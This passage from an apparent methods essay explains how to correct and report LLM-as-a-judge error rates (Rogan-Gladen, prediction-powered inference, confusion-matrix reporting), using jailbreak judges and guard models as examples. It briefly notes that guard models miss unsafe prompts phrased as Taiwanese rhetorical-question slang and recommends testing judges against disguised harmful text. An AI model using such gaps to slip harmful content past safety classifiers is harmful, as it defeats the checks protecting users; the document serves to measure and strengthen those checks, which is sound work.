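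Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, with "correct" as the positive class. In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If x is the true proportion of correct answers, the judge's raw score, the proportion it marks as correct, is expected to be 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x.

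| True accuracy | Raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | −8 |

The judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. At a true accuracy of 75%, each type of error affects 7.5% of all answers, so the two cancel out. The raw score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it.

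Apart from sampling error, this judge should never give a raw score below 30%. If it did, the corrected estimate would be negative. Lee and colleagues truncate their intervals at 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate far outside that range suggests that the judge's error rates no longer apply.

### Multiplying by precision

Some safety papers multiply the flag rate by the judge's precision instead. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends this, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it to rank attacks. The product is the share of all responses that the judge correctly flagged. It leaves out the false alarms but doesn't add the missed cases, so it equals the true rate times the judge's sensitivity.

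On Gao's 596 responses, Phi-3.5-mini flagged 36.2% and had a precision of 0.81. Multiplying the two gives 29%, which is further from the true share of 45.3% than the uncorrected rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives (0.362 − 0.126) / 0.522, or 45.3%. This necessarily matches the true share because the error rates come from the same 596 responses, so it doesn't test the method.

Dividing the product by the sensitivity would also give 45.3% here. But precision depends on the true rate of harmful answers, so neither version works for a model with a different rate. The next table keeps Phi's sensitivity and false positive rate fixed and changes only the true rate.

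| True rate | Flag rate | Flag rate × 0.81 | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| 45.3% | 36% | 29% | 45.3% |
| 90% | 60% | 48% | 90% |

Multiplying every model's measured rate by the same precision gives an estimate that is more than twice the true rate for the safest model and just over half the true rate for the most harmful one. Measuring precision separately for each model or attack, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does for attacks, removes the error caused by differences in prevalence, but not the error caused by harmful responses the judge missed. That study couldn't use the Rogan-Gladen estimator because it had no human labels for responses the judge didn't flag.

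*A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests collecting several flagged responses to a request before counting the attack as successful. In its sample, 22% of flagged responses were real successes. If errors were independent, ten flagged responses would include at least one real success 92% of the time. But errors on the same request are probably correlated, which would lower the 92%.

### The cost of measuring the error rates

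The judge's error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. With n judged items, and human labels for m₁ positive and m₀ negative items, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n + x² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁ + (1 − x)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀] / J²

The first term is ordinary sampling error in the flag rate, and the other two come from estimating sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Judging more items shrinks only the first term. Because the terms are divided by J², halving J doubles the margin of error even if nothing else changes.

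Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels for each class. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whereas intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the point where the errors cancel. But the corrected intervals are wide. At a true accuracy of 50%, the formula gives a margin of about 10 points either way, compared with 7 points if people had labelled 200 random answers without using the judge.

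Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected rate is better than one based on human labels alone, assuming the judge is equally accurate on both classes and can judge an unlimited number of items. At a true rate of 50%, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. In many safety tests, far fewer than 17% of responses are found to be harmful.

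None of seven judges passed this test on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini passed on AlpacaEval, another benchmark for comparing answers.

A tester can use fewer labels by assigning more of them to the class that adds most to the variance of the corrected rate. When harm is rare, this is usually the safe class, because the false positive rate then applies to nearly every item. Lee and colleagues start with about ten labels per class, make rough estimates of the error rates, and use those estimates to divide the remaining labels.

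### When error rates differ between models

Reusing one set of error rates for several models requires fewer labels, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for each model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates.

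The next table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

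In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, and the interval excluded zero by a wide margin. With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correction also reversed the order, putting Gemma 21.8 points behind.

The cause was mainly a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With Qwen's error rates, the estimator treated nearly all of Gemma's rejected answers as wrong. It put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, although the raw score was 70% and the true accuracy was 77%.

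With shared error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. In biology, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction made the raw difference about 2.6 times larger. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so the correction can't fix a ranking that is reversed in the raw scores. It also multiplies the effect of any mismatch in error rates by 1/J.

Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the biology interval then covered more than 100 points. J on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so the verdicts contained almost no information that could be used to correct the rate.

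In maths, both judges were better, and the measured differences in J between the models could have been due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal. Shared error rates can therefore mislead even when a check finds no significant difference in J, especially when two models are close.

Safety tests can fail in the same way. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed a much larger share of the successful attacks against Llama-3 than against Llama-2. Correcting Llama-3's flag rate of 1.9% with the error rates from Llama-2 would lower it to 0.9%, but the attack success rate based on human labels was 5.0%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that differences in error rates between attack methods can also change the ranking of attacks.

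Assuming that each judge has the same error rates for every model has also worked. Jain and colleagues, who studied feedback on student programs, fitted the flag-rate equation to all 196 combinations of 14 judges and 14 models at once. They estimated each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates, using human labels for five models. The largest error in the estimated share was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for their best voting rule. But the shares were easy to predict, since five of the six models with human labels had true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%.

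### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the items, and the tester subtracts the judge's flag rate on that sample from the human rate. Adding this difference to the judge's flag rate on the remaining items gives the estimate. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge receives. All the methods fit one formula:

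estimate = human rate in sample + w × (flag rate on the rest − flag rate in sample)

Suppose people find 44% of 200 sampled responses harmful, while the judge flags 38% of the sample and 36% of the other 10,000 responses. The sample apparently has a slightly higher share of harmful responses than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below 44%. If the judge's J is 0.52, the methods give these results.

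| Method | Weight w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 44.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 42.9% |
| PPI | 1 | 42.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J = 1.92 | 40.2% |

PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues derive a formula for this weight in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). When the judged set is much larger than the sample, the best weight is close to the precision of "harmful" plus the precision of "safe", minus 1. As the judge's labels approach random guesses, this weight falls to zero and PPI++ relies on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen weight, 1/J, instead grows without limit, which increasingly magnifies random differences between the sample and the rest.

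In Fiedler's results, PPI++ with the same total number of labels as the shared correction estimated the maths gap at −0.9 points, and its interval (−8.4 to +5.9) contained the true value. In biology it got the sign right but overestimated the gap, at +14.9 points (+5.9 to +23.7) instead of the true +4.8. Doubling the labels hardly changed this. PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled questions when the judges are this weak, so an unrepresentative sample could plausibly explain the overestimate, though Fiedler did not test this.

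Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give a width of about 0.25 by the textbook formula, so the judges added little or no precision.

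A better judge does add information. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a formula for how many human labels a PPI++ estimate is worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / all items))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With 200 labels among 10,200 responses and the correlations in Gao's data, the result is about 220 for Qwen2.5-7B, 280 for Phi-3.5-mini and 570 for the HarmBench classifier.

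PPI requires the labelled sample to resemble the items being measured. Suppose the example judge of Lee and colleagues grades a model whose true accuracy is 50%, but the labels come from an older set where 25% of answers were correct. The judge overstates accuracy by 20 points on the old set and by 10 on the new one, so PPI subtracts 20 points from the raw score of 60% and gives 40%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 50%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. It is therefore better for reusing old labels when only prevalence has changed. PPI++ is better when testers can label a random sample of the responses they want to measure.

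### High agreement is not enough

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its raw verdicts as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no true difference, where a standard test should report a difference 5% of the time. When biased judges gave yes-or-no verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, often called "almost perfect" agreement, tests on their raw verdicts reported a difference about 37% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. Tests corrected with PPI reported false differences close to 5% of the time.

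Agreement is an average over all items, so it can be high even if the judge slightly favors one group, for example because that group's texts are longer. Such a bias can be easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge has little random error.

The same thing happened with real essays by students learning English. Six language models rated 860 essays on four topics from 1 to 5, and their averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. A test on the raw model scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but a test on human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the PPI-corrected test gave p = 0.31, and it produced false positives in 5% of 300 random draws of those labels.

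Arawjo provides these corrections in a software package, evalstats. Arawjo advises against using the same labels to improve the judge's prompt and to correct its scores, because the prompt would then fit those items and the correction would underestimate the judge's errors on other items. Perfect agreement between the judge and the labels on a small sample causes a similar problem, because PPI then treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false positive and one invented false negative to the labels for each group, and disclosing this.

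### What correction cannot repair

A corrected rate estimates the rate people would have found using the same definition of success. The correction doesn't make rates with different definitions comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to judging two medical treatments by survival after two years for one and three years for the other. Similarly, a rate based on one attempt per request isn't comparable to a rate based on the best of many attempts, even if both are free of judge errors.

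Correction also adjusts the overall rate without changing any individual verdict. Phi-3.5-mini's rate rises from 36.2% to 45.3%, but its 41 false alarms and 95 misses remain. The corrected rate implies that 54 more responses are harmful than the judge flagged, but doesn't identify them. A team that releases all 380 responses Phi labels "safe" would still release 95 harmful ones.

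## What should a report on a binary judge contain?

A report on a binary judge should contain the four counts of the confusion matrix, the conditions under which the judge produced them, and the precision to expect in real use. It can also include accuracy and macro-F1, although readers can calculate both from the counts. Published evaluations usually contain much less. Lee and colleagues note that most evaluations that use language models as judges give a single estimate without an interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

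### A minimum report

Most of the items below come from published guidelines, but no single guideline includes them all. Items marked "inference" go beyond the guidelines and follow from how precision is calculated.

| Item | Failure it exposes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts | Judges with equal accuracy and macro-F1 can make opposite errors | Madeyski and colleagues, for every model, dataset and prompt |
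| Precision and recall of both labels, with intervals | One label can be far less reliable than the other, or too rare to assess | Opitz and Di Cursi and colleagues for scores by class; Fiedler for both recalls with intervals; always including the precision of "safe" is inference |
| Prevalence and flag rate | The judge overuses one answer | Di Cursi and colleagues for prevalence; flag rate is inference |
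| Unreadable or refused answers, and the rule for scoring them | Leaving out difficult items makes a judge look better | Madeyski and colleagues; Di Cursi and colleagues |
| Exact prompt, model version and threshold | Another version or wording may shift the errors to the other class | Chehbouni and colleagues for prompt and version; threshold is inference |
| Results for each data source | A good average can hide a source on which the judge fails | Madeyski and colleagues; Chehbouni and colleagues |
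| Range over several prompts and runs | The published result may come from one lucky prompt or run | Madeyski and colleagues for consistency; giving the full range is inference |
| Precision at the prevalence expected in use | A test set with many harmful items makes flags look too reliable | Opitz for the method; requiring it is inference |

Only one of these guidelines is specifically about safety judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that every paper that reports an attack success rate name its judge and give the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled responses from the same data. It also recommends at least one test in which someone disguises harmful text to fool the judge.

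How a report counts invalid verdicts can change which judge looks better. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. 108 of GPT-5.5's 21,600 verdicts and 979 of Claude's were invalid. On a human-labelled sample, Claude agreed with the annotators' majority on 91.5% of responses and GPT-5.5 on 90.8%. But Claude's figure leaves out 24 of the 997 responses, for which it gave no valid verdict. Counting those as errors lowers Claude's agreement to 89.3%, below GPT-5.5's.

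Unreadable answers should probably be scored the way the finished system will treat them. Madeyski and colleagues recommend counting unclassifiable items as positives, because in literature screening a person would have to read them. This is right for any judge that passes difficult items to a reviewer. But an automatic filter might let an item through when it can't parse the verdict, and a test of that filter should count the item as "safe".

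Results by source matter because errors often cluster. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested guard models on prompts from Taiwan. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 unsafe prompts, and about 69% of the missed prompts took the form of a rhetorical question common in Taiwanese internet slang. Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them on political topics. A company that knew about either problem could correct it, but an overall score doesn't show these patterns.

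Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the model version, date of access, sampling settings, final prompt, and a plan to re-evaluate any judge that stays in use. They point out that some papers name their judge only as "ChatGPT", although providers may update or withdraw proprietary models without notice.

### A worked example

Phi-3.5-mini, one of the four jailbreak judges in Gao's comparison, is an example of how little space most of these items need. The precision and recall intervals are Wilson intervals, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends for yes-or-no data in small tests.

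| Measure | Calculation | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP 175, FP 41, FN 95, TN 285 | 596 responses |
| Prevalence | 270 / 596 | 45.3% |
| Flag rate | 216 / 596 | 36.2% |
| Precision of "harmful" | 175 / 216 | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |
| Precision of "safe" | 285 / 380 | 0.75 (0.70–0.79) |
| Recall of "harmful" | 175 / 270 | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) |
| Recall of "safe" | 285 / 326 | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) |
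| Youden's J | 0.648 + 0.874 − 1 | 0.52 (0.45–0.59) |
| Precision of "harmful" at 10%, 5% and 1% prevalence | Bayes' rule | 0.36, 0.21 and 0.05 |
| Precision of "safe" at 10%, 5% and 1% prevalence | Bayes' rule | 0.96, 0.98 and 0.996 |

The precision values at lower prevalence assume that the error rates stay the same, and they are uncertain even then. If each error rate can be anywhere in its interval, the precision of "harmful" at 5% prevalence is between 0.16 and 0.28.

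Gao also documents most of the test conditions, including the three annotators behind each reference label, the model's 4-bit compression and the full prompt. The judge saw only the first 512 tokens of each response. The first token of its answer, "Yes" or "No", decided the verdict, so there was no threshold to set. The paper lacks some things a complete report would include: results for other prompts, repeated runs and the two types of request in the data, and a rule for answers other than "Yes" or "No".

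The one-line version of this report is "accuracy 0.77, macro-F1 0.76". That line leaves out that the judge missed 95 harmful responses but raised only 41 false alarms, which makes the attack success rate computed from its verdicts nine points too low. It also leaves out that one in four "safe" verdicts is wrong.

Adding the class sizes to the one-line version would not solve this. With 270 harmful and 326 safe responses, the following judges all have an accuracy of 0.77 and a macro-F1 of 0.76 after rounding.

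| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Precision of "harmful" | Precision of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | 14 | 121 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41 | 95 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Strictest | 140 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

### What to emphasize for each use

Suppose Phi-3.5-mini keeps its error rates and judges 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful. It would flag 32 harmful responses and 119 safe ones.

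| Use | Figures to put first | Result for Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking | Precision of "harmful" and false positive rate | 119 of 151 blocked responses are safe |
| Triage for human review | Recall of "harmful" and flag rate | Reviewers read 151 responses and find 32 of the 50 harmful ones |
| Release decision | Precision of "safe" | 18 of 849 released responses are harmful |
| Comparison of models | Both recalls, separately for each model | Unknown, because the data pool responses from many models |

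With automatic blocking, nobody corrects a false alarm before it affects a user. Chu and colleagues report that, in their experience running guard models, false alarms can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs. In their test, where 20% of prompts were unsafe, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.84 for "unsafe". They put the natural share of unsafe prompts at 7.18%, and at that share the same error rates give a precision of 0.62.

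Even 7.18% may be too high, because a language model wrote almost half of the unsafe prompts in the data. In the original chat logs, annotators found only 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012, or 0.23%. The true share could be higher, because they read only the 930 prompts that an automatic filter had selected. At a prevalence of 0.23%, precision would be about 0.05. When the expected prevalence is this uncertain, a report should give precision at several prevalence values.

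When a judge is used for triage, recall shows how much harm never reaches a reviewer, and the flag rate determines how much reviewers have to read. A judge with low precision can still be useful if reviewers have enough time.

Before a release decision, a team should decide how many missed cases it can accept. Madeyski and colleagues recommend setting this limit before the test. If the judge exceeds it, they recommend returning the task to people or changing the prompt or model. A team that sets the limit after the test can choose one that its judge already meets.

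For comparisons between models, Fiedler asks for the judge's J on each model's responses and the differences between them, all with intervals. Authors should also state whether they corrected the scores and whether they used the same error rates for every model. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of searching for a correction that gives a better result.

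### How many labels are enough?

Human labels are expensive, but most of this report needs only the labels already used to compute accuracy, because those labels also give the four counts. Only narrow intervals and separate results by source require more.

Estimating a proportion with a 95% interval takes about 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h² items, where p is the expected proportion and h is the margin of error.

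| Expected precision or recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 0.80 | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 139 | 385 |

These are numbers of truly harmful items for recall of "harmful" and of flagged items for precision. Measuring a recall of 0.80 to within five points therefore takes 246 truly harmful items. If 5% of items are harmful, a random sample would need about 4,900 items to contain that many. A test set that is half harmful needs only 492, and it gives the same recall if its harmful items resemble those in real use.

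Precision costs less to measure because only the items the judge flagged need human labels. Suppose a judge with Phi's error rates has classified 10,000 responses, 5% of them harmful, and a team can pay for 500 human labels.

| Responses to label | Margin for precision of "harmful" | Interval for recall of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 9 points either way | about 0.45–0.80 |
| 250 flagged and 250 passed | 5 points either way | about 0.45–0.82 |

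The second plan improves the estimate of precision but leaves recall almost as uncertain as before, because the estimate of all missed harm depends on the roughly five harmful responses expected among the 250 passed ones. A team that mainly cares about missed harm should label more of the passed responses. Either way, the team has to weight the two groups by their true shares before calculating recall.

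Reporting results by source requires the most labels. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) validated its judge on 200 responses and acknowledges that most categories of harm had too few examples for reliable estimates. Rare labels have the same problem. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), a study of question-answering systems with false information planted in their sources, the judge agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 responses. But it used the label "correct with detection" only 33 times, and 17 of those verdicts were wrong. The interval for the label's precision runs from 0.33 to 0.65. Such results are still worth publishing if the counts are included, because readers can see how little data they rest on and combine them with results from other tests.

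Experts disagree about which confidence interval to use. Madeyski and colleagues advise against intervals based on the binomial distribution, such as Wilson's, because the papers in a literature review are not independent of each other. Their objection is strong if a test contains many responses to the same prompt, in which case it is better to treat each prompt and all its responses as one unit. The objection is weaker if the team draws its labelled items at random from the collection it wants to describe, because random selection justifies the interval even when the items are related.

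They suggest drawing repeated subsamples without replacement, but this can make the interval too narrow. If a team has 500 labelled items and draws subsamples of 400, the results vary only half as much as results from new random samples of 500 would.

### Objections to fuller reporting

A confusion matrix is only four numbers, so a paper that tests many judges can still report one for each. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write tools for finding bugs in code, gives six matrices in a single sentence. The judge agrees with the human majority on 95 of 100 items in the first matrix and 92 in the third. The counts also show that the precision of the positive and negative labels is 0.88 and 0.97 in the first, but 0.96 and 0.83 in the third. Longer results can go in an appendix or a data file. A file with every verdict and label is best, because readers can then break results down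 by source and calculate intervals that account for related items.

Leaderboards need one number to rank judges, but they can publish the counts next to it. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test in which nine models screened 9,695 software-engineering papers, 515 of them relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 94.4%, but missed 326 relevant papers. GPT-4o was 81.7% accurate. It missed only 30 relevant papers but wrongly included 1,743 irrelevant ones, compared with Claude's 213. Of these two, GPT-4o is the better choice if missing a relevant paper is more than about five times as bad as including an irrelevant one. Readers need the counts to make this choice. Opitz also suggests naming several winners when there is no strong case for one score.

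A more serious objection is that the human labels may be wrong. Suppose a perfect judge reads 50 harmful and 950 safe responses, and annotators mislabel 2% of each group. They would label 49 of the harmful responses and 19 of the safe ones as "harmful". The judge would appear to have missed those 19, so its measured recall would be 49 out of 68, or 0.72, while its measured accuracy would be 0.98.

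Wrong labels also affect accuracy and macro-F1, so they are no reason to report only those scores. In this example, the low recall would prompt someone to check the labels. A report can help by stating how many people labelled each item and how often they disagreed. *CheckerBench* had three annotators independently label all 600 items and measured their agreement before any majority vote.

A second judge does not replace these checks. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* treats agreement between its two automated judges only as supporting evidence. Asking annotators how sure they are may not help much either, because the paper's only annotator reported high confidence in 199 of 200 labels.

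Annotators should recheck some items where the judge and the original label agree, as well as those where they differ. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct labels that were wrongly counted as the judge's errors, but it would miss items that both the judge and the original annotators got wrong.
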